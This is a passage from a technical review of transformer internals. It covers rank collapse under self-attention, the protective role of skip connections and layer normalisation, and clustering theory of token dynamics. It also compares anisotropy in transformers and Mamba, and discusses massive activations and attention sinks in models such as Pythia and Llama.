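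$$\mathrm{res}(X) = X - \mathbf{1}x^{\top}, \quad \text{with } x \text{ chosen to minimise } \|X - \mathbf{1}x^{\top}\|$$

This is roughly the same as centring the hidden states within the sequence. The theorem also needs a number $\beta$ that limits the weights: in every head, the norm of the combined query-key matrix times the norm of the combined value-output matrix is at most $\beta$. For $L$ layers with $H$ heads each and queries of size $d_{qk}$,

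$$\|\mathrm{res}(X^L)\| \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\,\|\mathrm{res}(X)\|^{3^L}, \qquad c = 4\beta H/\sqrt{d_{qk}}$$

(The norm here is the square root of the largest column sum times the largest row sum, both of absolute values.)

The bound implies that each layer turns a residual of size $r$ into one of size at most $c\,r^3$, so the quantity $\sqrt{c}\,r$ is at most cubed. If that quantity starts at 0.5, three layers bring the bound on it down to 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007. This convergence is doubly exponential because the exponent itself grows exponentially. If the quantity starts above 1, cubing makes it larger and the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. The guarantee therefore requires small weights or tokens that are already fairly similar, although Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside this range in their experiments.

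The extra speed comes from the attention weights, which the two-token example held fixed. Write each token as the common part plus its own deviation, $x_i = m + r_i$. Leaving out biases and scaling, the score of token $j$ for token $i$ is

$$x_i^{\top} W x_j = m^{\top}Wm + r_i^{\top}Wm + m^{\top}Wr_j + r_i^{\top}Wr_j$$

The first two terms are the same for every $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. The third term varies with $j$ but is the same for every $i$. On its own, it would give all tokens the same weights and therefore the same average, making them identical after a single layer. Only the last term makes the weights differ between tokens, and it is quadratic in the deviations. These differences in weights then multiply the differences between the tokens, which adds one more power and gives $r^3$.

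The two tokens show the effect if the model recomputes their weights at every layer. If the score is proportional to the product of the tokens' signed distances from 0.5, scaled so that the first layer's weights are again 0.75 and 0.25, the first layer cuts the gap to 0.5. The second layer's weights are then about 0.57 and 0.43, so it cuts the gap to 0.07, and the third layer cuts it to 0.0002.

### Paths through the heads

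With several heads per layer, Dong and colleagues expand the network into paths. Each layer's output is a sum over its heads, so the output of the whole stack is a sum over every way of picking one head per layer:

$$X^L = \sum_{\text{paths}} P_{\text{path}}\, X\, W_{\text{path}}$$

up to a bias that is the same for all tokens. $P_{\text{path}}$ is the product of the attention matrices along the path and mixes the tokens, while $W_{\text{path}}$ is the product of the value-output matrices and acts on each token separately. Every path behaves like a network with a single head and collapses doubly exponentially. The number of paths, $H^L$, grows only exponentially, so adding them up does not rescue the output.

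Skip connections let a path bypass any layer, so $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths go through exactly $l$ of the $L$ layers, where $H$ is the number of heads per layer. In a model with BERT's 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, one path bypasses every layer and delivers the input unchanged, 144 pass through a single head, and nearly 9 trillion go through all 12 layers. Dong and colleagues hypothesise that the short paths keep the tokens from becoming alike.

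For networks with skip connections, the paper proves only that infinitely many settings of the weights keep the residual from ever shrinking. Its simplest example sets all value matrices to zero, so attention does nothing. The result also concerns the residual's absolute size. In the two-token example, the absolute gap grows at every layer even though the tokens become more alike in relative terms.

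An MLP processes each token on its own, so it cannot make two identical tokens differ, but it can magnify a small difference between them. The bound multiplies $\beta$ by the MLP's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the MLP can stretch the distance between two inputs. This gives a looser upper limit on the residual, which allows slower collapse but does not prove it.

### What happens when the skip connections go

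Dong and colleagues ran BERT, XLNet and ALBERT (a BERT variant that uses the same weights in every layer) on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. They measured collapse as the norm of the residual divided by the norm of the whole uncentred matrix. Without skip connections, all three networks collapsed rapidly, both before and after training. Keeping the MLPs did not seem to help, but they caution that removing the skip connections gives a trained MLP inputs unlike any in its training. An MLP did help in a toy task, where a one-layer transformer learned to trace two circular arcs and then ran on its own predictions. With attention alone, the two traces merged at one point, and adding either an MLP or a skip connection slowed or stopped this.

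They also isolated individual paths in six-layer networks trained on small tasks. Paths through a single head reached an accuracy above 0.8 at memorising random labels and above 0.6 at sorting letters, while long paths did little better than guessing. This fits the hypothesis about short paths, at least in networks this small.

More recent experiments vary the strength of the skip connection. *Controllable AI* (2026) reproduces measurements on ALBERT and on Mamba, a model without attention, in which a factor $\lambda$ multiplies the skip connection. Both models collapse near $\lambda = 0$ and recover as $\lambda$ moves away from zero in either direction. In *Force without transmission* (2026), networks of 9 to 11 million parameters collapsed when the skip connection was weakened. With the skip connection intact, neither a gradual increase in weight decay nor larger initial weights caused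 collapse. An extra loss term, meant to spread the collapsed hidden states back out, failed because almost none of its gradient reached the attention weights of the blocks that completed the collapse. Restoring the skip connection raised the rank, but the network's loss did not return to a normal level. In practice, the skip connection seems to be the main protection against collapse, although the theoretical proof that it protects is weak.

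### Masks, normalisation and exact rank

In most current language models attention is causal: each token can draw on its own vector and on those of earlier tokens, but not on later ones. Dong and colleagues' proof does not cover this case. In 2024, Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, proved collapse for a much wider class of masks, the rules about which tokens may attend to which. Apart from limits on the weights, collapse requires only one token that all the others can attend to, directly or through intermediaries. In a causal model the first token plays that part. After $t$ layers without normalisation, the distance from collapse is at most

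$$C\,(1-\varepsilon^{r})^{t/r}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a lower limit on the attention weight between any permitted pair and $r$ is the number of steps from the central token to the most distant one. With an ordinary causal mask $r$ is 1. If tokens can look back only 100 positions, a text of 1,001 tokens has $r = 10$, so local attention has a slower guaranteed rate. But the guarantee means little at realistic depths. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $r = 10$, the bracket is $1 - 10^{-20}$, and no model has enough layers for that to matter.

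Layer normalisation rescales each token by a different factor, which one matrix applied to all tokens cannot do. Wu and colleagues therefore corrected Dong and colleagues' claim that layer normalisation plays no role in the collapse because its rescaling can be folded into the value matrix. They found that with layer normalisation, tokens still collapse exponentially if the value matrices are orthogonal (they rotate vectors without stretching them) and the starting vectors meet a mild condition. With other value matrices, the tokens can settle into states of any rank from one to full, and for suitable matrices a general class of inputs never collapses. The network they studied has no skip connections or MLPs, so layer normalisation and well-chosen value matrices can prevent collapse without them.

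Cirrincione (2026) concludes in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* that, under mild conditions, a layer normalisation step preserves the number of dimensions spanned by the differences between tokens. This is compatible with the earlier result, although the two appear to conflict, because each step still changes the relative lengths of the vectors, and over many layers these changes can determine where the vectors end up.

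Cirrincione also claims that skip connections generically prevent exact collapse without MLPs, because adding the attention output to a low-rank matrix of hidden states almost always raises its rank. This is weaker than it sounds because exact rank counts a direction however little the tokens differ along it, so tokens can come within a billionth of each other with no loss of rank. The theorem also covers "almost every" low-rank input in the sense of volume, but low-rank matrices have zero volume among all matrices, so the statement is true whatever attention does. Skip connections also can't separate tokens that are already identical, because those tokens receive identical attention outputs. Cirrincione acknowledges that the rank does not always increase, and cites a preprint with conditions under which skip connections alone fail.

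### Two ways to fail before training starts

Cosine similarity is a more useful guide to near-collapse than exact rank. In *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) calculated how the average cosine similarity between tokens in a sequence changes from layer to layer in a network with random initial weights. The result depends on the size of the query and key weights. If they are small, the attention scores hardly differ, so attention is nearly uniform and every token receives almost the same average, which leads to rank collapse. If they are large, each token puts most of its attention on a few others, determined arbitrarily by the random weights. The tokens stay different, but training becomes unstable. This is called entropy collapse because concentrated attention weights have low entropy. In the limit of very long sequences, a sharp threshold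 separates the two kinds of collapse.

Skip connections help only against rank collapse, so Giorlandino and Goldt recommend small query and key weights together with strong skip connections. Their equations show how strong. Let $\rho$ be the average cosine and $\alpha$ the factor on the skip connection. With uniform attention, value matrices that preserve length on average, normalisation after the block and no MLP, the equations simplify to

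$$\frac{\rho_{\text{new}}}{1-\rho_{\text{new}}} = \left(1+\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\right)\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

With the standard $\alpha = 1$, the ratio doubles at every layer, so a cosine of 0.01 reaches about 0.98 after 12 layers. With $\alpha = 3$, the cosine would still be below 0.04. Most newer models normalise before the block instead. The residual stream then keeps growing and each new attention output is a smaller part of it, so the ratio ends up growing by about 1 per layer instead of doubling. Giorlandino and Goldt likewise predict much later collapse for this arrangement.

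The cosines measured in an untrained BERT closely matched the predictions. When 60-layer BERT-style models were trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, those that started in either failure regime did not learn. In causal models, the first few tokens have little context to average over, so the sequence as a whole does not collapse, though tokens late in a long text still can.

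### Tokens as particles

Another line of theory treats the layer number as time and the tokens as particles. Normalisation keeps each token on a sphere, and attention moves it around:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = (I - x_ix_i^{\top})\sum_j p_{ij}\,V x_j, \qquad p_{ij} \propto e^{x_i^{\top}Ax_j}$$

$V$ is the value matrix, $A$ combines the queries and keys, and the first bracket removes any movement that would take the token off the sphere. In the simplest version, $V$ is the identity and $A$ is the identity times a number $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in Dong and colleagues' theorem). Tokens then only attract one another and eventually converge to a single point.

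Tokens can take a very long time to merge. Suppose they have formed two tight groups at right angles and $\beta$ is 10. A token then gives each member of its own group $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as much weight as each member of the other group, so the groups barely affect each other. In *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, Rigollet (2025) describes a general pattern in which tokens spend a long time in several clusters before they merge. Such long-lived states are called metastable. A real model, with a few dozen layers, could stop well before the merger.

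Other value matrices change even the final state. In a causal model the first token attends only to itself, so $V$ acts on it again and again until it points along $V$'s leading eigenvector, the direction that $V$ stretches most (assuming that the eigenvalues are positive and distinct). A 2024 conjecture by Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet held that for such matrices nearly all starting positions lead every later token to that direction or its exact opposite. Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, disproved it with two tokens in a plane. $V$ stretches the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 3, and the first token sits at $(1, 0)$. If the second token is at $(-0.8, 0.6)$ and gives itself two thirds of its attention, the attention output is

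$$\tfrac{1}{3}(8, 0) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-6.4, 1.8) = (-1.6, 1.2) = 2\,(-0.8, 0.6)$$

The output points in exactly the same direction as the token, so after normalisation the token is unchanged. The state is also stable, including in a version with skip connections and separate layers. In a simulation of 20,000 random starts, 38 per cent ended in a state of this kind. Yi also constructed a stable state of three tokens at least 90 degrees apart.

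Randomness can have a similar effect. Fedorov (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, proved that random value matrices at initialisation prevent collapse to a single cluster as the number of layers goes to infinity. This seems to contradict Giorlandino and Goldt, whose random networks collapse. The results probably differ because Giorlandino and Goldt let the width go to infinity, where a random value matrix preserves the angles between tokens almost perfectly, while the random disturbances remain in Fedorov's limit.

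### Tests on trained weights

Two 2026 papers put the weights of trained models into the theory's equations. In *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method*, Li and Altafini (2026) focused on the product of a layer's output and value matrices. They dropped the MLPs and replaced layer normalisation with rescaling to length one. In ALBERT, where this product is the same at every layer, all tokens converged to its principal eigenvector, and the two-group end states that the theory allows for a single head did not appear. In *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, Altafini (2026) found the same convergence in ALBERT and proved that the principal eigenvector is the one with the most positive eigenvalue, even if a negative eigenvalue is larger in magnitude. This fits the two-token example, where the skip connection turned the factor $v$ into $1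 + v$.

In GPT-2, BERT and GPT-Neo (an open model in the style of GPT-3), the matrices differ from layer to layer. Li and Altafini found that nearly every layer still tilts the tokens towards its own principal eigenvector, but the alignment stays weak because that eigenvector changes at each layer and the leading eigenvalue is barely larger than the next. Trained attention weights therefore do pull tokens towards common directions. How much of this effect remains when the model's MLPs are included is a separate question.

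*Do Metastable Token Clusters exist in Trained Transformers?*, the first in a series of posts on the particle account, describes tests on complete models: four sizes of GPT-2, BERT, and two sizes of ALBERT. Clusters formed in every model on every real text, and they persisted over runs of layers before reorganising, as the theory predicts. Two other predictions failed. In the simplest particle model, the interaction energy, which is higher the closer the tokens are, can only increase, but it fell at some point in every trained model. The theory also predicts faster collapse in wider models, but the wider ALBERT collapsed more slowly. After as many as 48 passes through its layer, its effective rank on long texts was still above 55, while the narrower model's fell to about 1.4 on a Wikipedia paragraph.

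The energy prediction assumes identity matrices, which no trained model has, so its failure is not very surprising. The post attributes the difference between the ALBERT models to their value matrices. Negative eigenvalues in those matrices could push tokens apart, but so could the MLPs. Comparing two models also cannot separate the effect of width from the effects of whatever else differs between them. The smaller ALBERT does eventually collapse, but 48 passes is four times the depth at which it was trained, so the collapse is weak evidence about normal use. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) proposes that training lets tokens escape from an initial phase of clustering, but that is a theoretical result about a simplified model.

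### Alike within a text or across texts

The post also reports that in the smallest GPT-2 the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9 peaked at 87 to 97 per cent on long texts. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) similarly reports that in actual transformers many tokens, if not all, have a cosine similarity of 1 with one another. Rank collapse could produce such figures, but so could a direction shared by all texts, and in GPT-2 Ethayarajh found words from the same sentence no more alike than words from different ones.

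If we treat each text as a cluster, the covariance of a cloud of tokens from many texts again splits into a part within texts and a part between them. Dong and colleagues' theorem is about the part within texts. If the tokens collapsed to a separate point for each text, that part would be zero, but the points for 10,000 texts could still spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. Conversely, the tokens within every text could differ greatly along one direction shared by all texts, which would give the cloud a dominant direction without any rank collapse.

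Attention could make tokens alike across texts as well as within a text, because the eigenvector in Li and Altafini's account depends only on the weights. If the tokens of every text converged to it, different texts would end up on the same axis. This happens in ALBERT without its MLPs, but the effect is weak in GPT-2. To tell the two kinds of similarity apart in a trained model, researchers have to compare the cosines of token pairs from the same text with those of pairs from different texts, because an average within single texts can't separate them.

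## Transformers compared with Mamba: whether attention causes the skew

Most language models have both attention and rare words, so measuring them cannot show which of the two makes hidden states anisotropic. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, therefore studied transformers in which word frequency should explain anisotropy less well or not at all. At every layer, they averaged the cosine similarity between random hidden states, without first subtracting the mean.

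On Wikipedia text, all five tested models that read characters or bytes had clearly anisotropic layers. The three that also predict characters or bytes (ByT5, CANINE-c and MANTa-LM) seemed even more anisotropic than the two that predict words or word fragments. In three families of speech models, the average was at least 0.2 in every layer. Image transformers varied more. ViT had a low average throughout, and MiT was close to isotropic, as were most of the convolutional image networks, which combine neighbouring pixels with fixed weights.

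Characters also differ in frequency, so the character models weaken the frequency explanation without excluding it. The image transformers are better evidence against it because they don't predict words. But MiT and CvT are nearly isotropic even though both have attention. Godey and colleagues list CvT with the convolutional networks, but it also uses self-attention. Attention alone is therefore not enough to make hidden states point the same way, and earlier results from ELMo, which has no attention, had already shown that it isn't necessary.

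Godey and colleagues also tested whether a model's average cosine rises and falls across layers with the length of its mean hidden state. It did in most models that use word fragments, but not in HuBERT, one Whisper model and CANINE-c, and they conclude that a shared shift does not always accompany anisotropy. (For image models the result is unclear. In an earlier version, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), they reported the correlation for some convolutional networks and not for transformers; the later version has it the other way round.) The test cannot rule out a shared direction, because for independently chosen pairs

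$$\mathbb{E}\,\cos(x,y) = \left\| \mathbb{E}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|} \right\|^2$$

When the average cosine between vectors is high, the mean of the vectors after scaling each to length one is always far from zero. The length of the unscaled mean can fail to track the average cosine because the variance also changes from layer to layer.

### Sharp attention and shifted queries

Godey and colleagues tested what attention does before training. They added the same vector to a set of random token embeddings and fed them to a single untrained BERT block. The outputs were slightly more alike than the inputs, however long the added vector was. Longer vectors also made attention sharper, raising the largest weights and lowering the smallest, though this effect was slight when the vector was short.

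They propose that training favours sharp attention and that shifting the queries and keys helps produce it. In MultiBERT, a set of retrained BERT models with published checkpoints, the average query and average key of almost every head came to point in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last. As training went on, the dot product of the two averages grew in magnitude, and attention became sharper in every layer.

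Part of this account fails because the softmax cancels any term in the score that is the same for every key, as in the analysis of rank collapse. The dot product of the average query and the average key is such a term, so its growth cannot sharpen attention. Adding a constant vector to all the keys cannot sharpen it either. A longer average query can, but only if the keys differ along its direction, and then all tokens favour the same few targets.

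BERT also adds a learned constant to every query and key, so their averages can move even if the mean hidden state is zero. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they show correlations, not causes, and that they have not proved that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

### Transformers with an isotropic last layer

In the same year, Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, reported a counterexample in the larger models of Pythia, a family of open models with public training checkpoints. These models have isotropic embedding spaces, meaning that the vectors lie evenly around the origin. Machina and Mercer found that the models optimise their final layer normalisation for isotropy. This could work because the learned shift can cancel a common mean and the learned scales can shrink a dominant coordinate.

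Much of the contradiction between the two titles disappears when we consider which layers were measured. Machina and Mercer analysed last-layer representations, according to *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026). In *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) measured the average cosine between tokens of the same input at every layer. In Pythia-2.8B it was about 0.7 through most of the model and fell to roughly 0.3 near the end. Machina and Mercer therefore have a good case against the claim that a transformer's output must be anisotropic, but their result doesn't show whether attention skews the intermediate layers.

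### How Mamba mixes tokens

Mamba is a language model without attention, and *Mamba* (2023) reports that it matches or exceeds strong transformers in several domains. It belongs to the state-space models, which read a text in order and keep a running memory of fixed size. At each token, a Mamba block projects the hidden state, blends it with the last few tokens through a short convolution, and updates the memory. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the update for Mamba-2, the simpler second version. In slightly reduced notation,

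$$H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + \tilde x_t b_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = H_t c_t$$

Here $\tilde x_t$ is the blended input, $H_t$ is the memory, and $a_t$ is a decay factor between 0 and 1. The model computes $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ from the current input, so it can keep the memory almost intact at one token and nearly erase it at the next. The block then multiplies each entry of $y_t$ by a gate that also depends on the token, projects the result down to the residual stream's width and adds it to the stream.

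Writing out the recurrence makes it comparable to attention:

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} (a_{j+1}\cdots a_t)\,(b_j\cdot c_t)\,\tilde x_j$$

The product $b_j\cdot c_t$ corresponds to the product of a key and a query in attention. With a constant decay of 0.9, a token ten positions back keeps 35 per cent of its weight and one fifty positions back keeps half a per cent. Unlike attention weights, Mamba's weights can be negative and have no fixed sum, so the averaging argument for attention does not apply directly. As mentioned earlier, Mamba can still collapse, making tokens alike, when its skip connection is weak enough.

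### Two pairs of models

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared Pythia-1.4B with Mamba-1.4B, and Falcon-7B with FalconMamba-7B. They ran 1,500 educational web texts of up to 512 tokens through each model and collected about 500,000 hidden states per layer. These came from the residual stream, not from Mamba's internal memory.

The Mamba models had a higher effective rank (computed from singular values) than transformers of the same size in all but the final layers. The transformers had much lower IsoScores, and their first principal component held a much larger share of the variance. Llama 3 and Qwen2 followed the same pattern. Effective rank increased with model size, but the other two measures hardly did. Five different samples of text gave nearly identical values, so sampling noise is not a concern.

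Hoang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they measured cosine similarity on inputs of 2,000 tokens, which contained either several documents or long lists of random identifiers. The average similarity was about 0.9 in most layers of GPT-Neo, 0.3 in Mamba2-2.7B and 0.1 in Mamba-2.8B. In Mamba-2.8B, it began to rise around layer 40 of 64 and reached 0.7 by the last layer. Mamba-2.8B is therefore more anisotropic than Pythia-2.8B at the output, and comparing only the last layers would lead to the opposite conclusion.

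They also measured networks with random weights. GPT-Neo's average cosine was between 0.75 and 1 with or without training, while an untrained Mamba2 stayed between 0 and 0.25. This is good evidence that the architecture affects how alike the tokens of one input are at the start of training. Their theorem adds little to this evidence because it compares how far one layer moves the hidden states, not how similar they become.

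Attention is only one of the differences between the members of each pair. Mamba also has no separate MLP blocks and about twice as many layers, so the midpoint is layer 24 in Mamba-1.4B and layer 12 in Pythia-1.4B. Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile, but training settings can matter too. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* found that larger batches consistently raise effective rank and that weaker weight decay substantially lowers it. That result concerns the output matrix rather than the hidden states, so training settings are only a possible confound here.

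Adding Llama and Qwen to the comparison does not remove these problems, because both models share most of the transformer design. It is better to train the competing architectures under the same conditions, several times each. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* does this for two-layer transformers and two kinds of recurrent network of matched capacity, with eight random seeds each. However, it uses only small synthetic tasks.

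### Attention layers inside a hybrid

AI21's Jamba2 combines attention and Mamba layers in one model, so width, training data and optimiser are the same for both. According to Hugging Face's *Jamba* page, every attention or Mamba layer in this family also has an MLP after it, which removes another difference.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that the first component's share of the variance rose after each attention layer and then declined steadily over the following Mamba layers. Effective rank fell after each attention layer and recovered steadily over the Mamba layers. They take this as strong evidence that attention is the main cause of the skew.

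The paper also reports that IsoScore rises after attention layers, which is almost certainly a slip. IsoScore is a rescaled participation ratio. If the first component's share of the variance goes from 50 to 90 per cent, the participation ratio falls from at least 2 to at most 1.23, however the remaining variance is distributed. If the share rises only very slightly, IsoScore could move either way, but the geometry the paper describes as typical of transformers has a low IsoScore, so the description only makes sense if the score falls.

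This is the best evidence so far that attention contributes to the skew, but it comes from very few layers. About one in eight layers in the Jamba family is an attention layer, and AI21 lists only two among the 28 layers of Jamba Reasoning 3B, a related model of the same size. Training may give these few layers specialised functions that ordinary transformers spread over many. According to AI21, Jamba2 has also had extensive further training, including reinforcement learning.

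The recovery also doesn't show that Mamba layers undo what attention did. Suppose an attention layer leaves a variance of 100 along one direction and a total of 100 along all the others. If each Mamba layer adds 50 to that total, the dominant direction's share falls from 50 to 40 to 33 per cent over two layers, although its variance is still 100.

### What the skew costs

If a skewed space holds less information, it should be easier to compress. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained a small autoencoder for each layer of Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B. Each autoencoder compressed a hidden state to $r$ numbers and then reconstructed it. They then replaced one token's hidden state with its reconstruction and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed.

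Tighter bottlenecks did similar damage in both models, except in Mamba's last layer, which was far more sensitive. With that layer excluded, the damage in the two models correlated across layers at 0.86 for $r = 64$ and 0.91 for $r = 512$. Concordance, a stricter measure that also penalises differences in level, was 0.64 for $r = 64$ and 0.83 for $r = 512$. The damage therefore follows a similar pattern across layers in both models, but its size differs noticeably at the tightest bottleneck. Pythia's dominant direction doesn't make it far more compressible than Mamba.

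For their next test they used probes of limited rank, which split the matrix of an ordinary linear probe in two. For a hidden state $h$,

$$\text{scores} = h\,A\,B, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad B\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times m}$$

With $r = 8$, the probe can use only eight numbers from the hidden state, each a learned combination of its coordinates, to choose among $m$ answers. The smallest $r$ that still gives good accuracy indicates how many dimensions the property needs. The data were Wikipedia sentences expressing 41 types of fact, such as a person's occupation or a country's official language. At equal rank, probes on the two architectures had closely matched accuracy in every layer.

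Two features of the test limit what this means. First, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz took the hidden state at the last token of the answer. For a sentence that places something in Europe, the probe's input is the hidden state at "Europe" and the correct output is "Europe". The probe can succeed by recognising the current word, so the result is better evidence about word identity than about stored facts. Second, stretching the space cannot change the best possible score at a given rank. If an invertible matrix $T$ turns $h$ into $hT$, the probe can use $T^{-1}A$ in place of $A$ and produce the same scores. The matched ranks show that a linear probe can recover the same information from both models. They could not have shown any harm from unequal variance, apart from difficulty in training the probe.

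Before training the probe, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also either removed the leading principal components for each type of fact or kept only those. Accuracy changed in much the same way in both architectures. If Pythia stored most of this information along its dominant directions, removing them should have lowered its accuracy much more than Mamba's. High variance is therefore a poor guide to where a property can be decoded.

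### Comparing the two spaces directly

CKA, the similarity measure for two sets of hidden states, can mislead in either direction when one space is skewed. As shown earlier, it can be close to 1 for two models that agree only along one dominant direction, but it can also be low for models that contain exactly the same information. Take a cloud with equal variance in $k$ directions and stretch it along those directions. The CKA between the original and the stretched version is

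$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sqrt{k}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{PR}{k}}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the stretched variances and $PR$ is their participation ratio. For the earlier example with variances of 100, 1, 1 and so on, this is $\sqrt{3.9/100}$, or about 0.2, even though either cloud can be reconstructed perfectly from the other.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz therefore whitened both models' hidden states before comparing them, multiplying them by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ so that every direction had equal variance over general text. They estimated the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from about 10,000 tokens of web text, because estimating it separately for each type of fact would have erased the structure they wanted to compare. After whitening, Pythia and Mamba were much more similar on sentences about a single type of fact than on general text. Without whitening, average CKA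 was also higher on the single-fact sentences, at 0.78 compared with 0.52 on general text.

Sample size may account for some of the whitened gap. For two unrelated clouds with the same participation ratio $\gamma$, CKA computed from $n$ tokens is about $\gamma/(n+\gamma)$ instead of zero. With $\gamma = 500$, that is 0.05 for 10,000 tokens but 0.33 for 1,000. This dataset has at most about 1,000 facts of any one type. Repeating the measurement on other samples of the same size, as Ben-Artzy and Schwartz did, cannot reveal this bias. The bias should matter less without whitening, because Pythia's participation ratio is then small. However, the hidden states are again those of the answer words, and two models that group occurrences of the same word will look similar for that reason alone.

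Finally, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz took 10,000 tokens of general text, found each token's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity in each model, and counted how many appeared on both lists. Chance would give an overlap of 0.1 per cent. The overlap was high at matching depths, including for the Falcon pair. Pythia's neighbourhoods already resembled Mamba's after about 4 per cent of Pythia's training, but its IsoScore and first-component share did not settle until about 25 per cent. The local arrangement of tokens therefore does not depend on the final degree of skew.

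The high overlap between Pythia's and Mamba's neighbour lists suggests that ordinary tokens differ little along Pythia's dominant direction. If that direction held most of the variance among ordinary tokens, it would largely determine which of them count as neighbours in Pythia, and the lists should then differ from Mamba's. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe the neighbour measure as unaffected by linear transformations, but this is true of cosine similarity only for rotations and uniform scaling. Stretching the hidden states along one direction can therefore change which tokens are neighbours.

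A few extreme tokens could supply the variance instead. In a sample of 500,000 hidden states from 1,500 texts, the first tokens make up only 0.3 per cent. If they lay 50 times as far from the others as a typical token lies from the mean, they would add about 7.5 times the variance of all the rest, and the first principal component would hold 88 per cent of the total. Removing that component would barely reduce a probe's accuracy. Attention could still cause the skew, but through how it treats the first position rather than by making all tokens alike.

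## Pythia and Llama: one very large first token and the compressed middle layers

In the early layers of Pythia, Llama and many other language models, the first token's hidden state grows to hundreds or thousands of times the length of the other tokens' hidden states. Nearly all of that length comes from extreme values in a few coordinates, which researchers call massive activations. Massive activations resemble the outlier coordinates of GPT-2 and BERT, but they appear on only a few tokens.

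*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the subject to two papers from 2024. Xiao and colleagues described attention sinks, uninformative tokens (usually the first) that receive most of the attention from many heads. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that some hidden-state coordinates of such tokens are 1,000 to 1,000,000 times larger than normal.

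In many models, the first token is a marker that the tokeniser adds to the start of every text. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) describes swapping this marker with the token at position 16 in three such models. Sinks then appeared both at the marker's new position and at the start of the text, so the marker and the first position both contribute to creating sinks.

An attention sink lets a head have almost no effect on the tokens it processes. Softmax weights sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even if no earlier token is relevant. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that in one head of Google's Gemma 7B, the start marker had the smallest value vector, so attending to it adds very little to the residual stream. Removing the marker spread the model's attention much more evenly over the text. Sinks therefore seem to limit the averaging that would otherwise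 make token representations alike.

### How the first token becomes so long

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the large values through several models. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP block of the second layer adds them to the residual stream, and the MLP block of the 31st of 32 layers adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The blocks in between change the affected coordinates 100 to 1,000 times less, so the vector stays almost the same for most of the network. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) had already described a similar rise and erasure in Llama 2 13B.

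For an affected coordinate $k$, Sun and colleagues found that the MLP's output is roughly

$$\lambda_k\,(s\cdot \tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalised hidden state, of length $\sqrt d$, $s$ is a trigger direction of length one, $\theta$ is the angle between them, and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant set by the weights. With a width of 4,096, a token at a cosine of 0.5 to the trigger direction gets $1024\,\lambda_k$. A token in a random direction gets about $\lambda_k$. The affected coordinates have nearly the same trigger direction, so they grow together and in fixed proportions.

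In a causal model, the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore the same linear function of its own vector in every text, and the model can learn to use this output to turn the vector towards the trigger direction. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and newlines sometimes produce them later in a text, because many heads in early layers make these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

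*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) located the onset in one layer of each model it examined. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7, where the first token's values lie mostly in coordinates that the normalisation before the MLP multiplies by large learned scales. The MLP then amplifies them much further. After this layer, the first token's hidden state has almost the same direction for every input, even though Qwen3-4B has no start marker. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, however, found that the large vector builds up in more than one stage in Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B.

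Shi and colleagues also tried masking the coordinates of the attention input that have the largest learned scales, from the onset layer onwards. On a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this weakened the sinks without removing them and slightly raised the average score on five benchmarks, from 64.4 to 64.9, with no further training. Because the mask changes only the attention input, the long vector remains in the residual stream, so the experiment provides little evidence about compression there.

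### Why one long vector lowers the entropy

The term "compression valley" comes from measurements by Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*. They stacked the hidden states of a single text as the rows of a matrix, without centring them, and computed an entropy from its singular values:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

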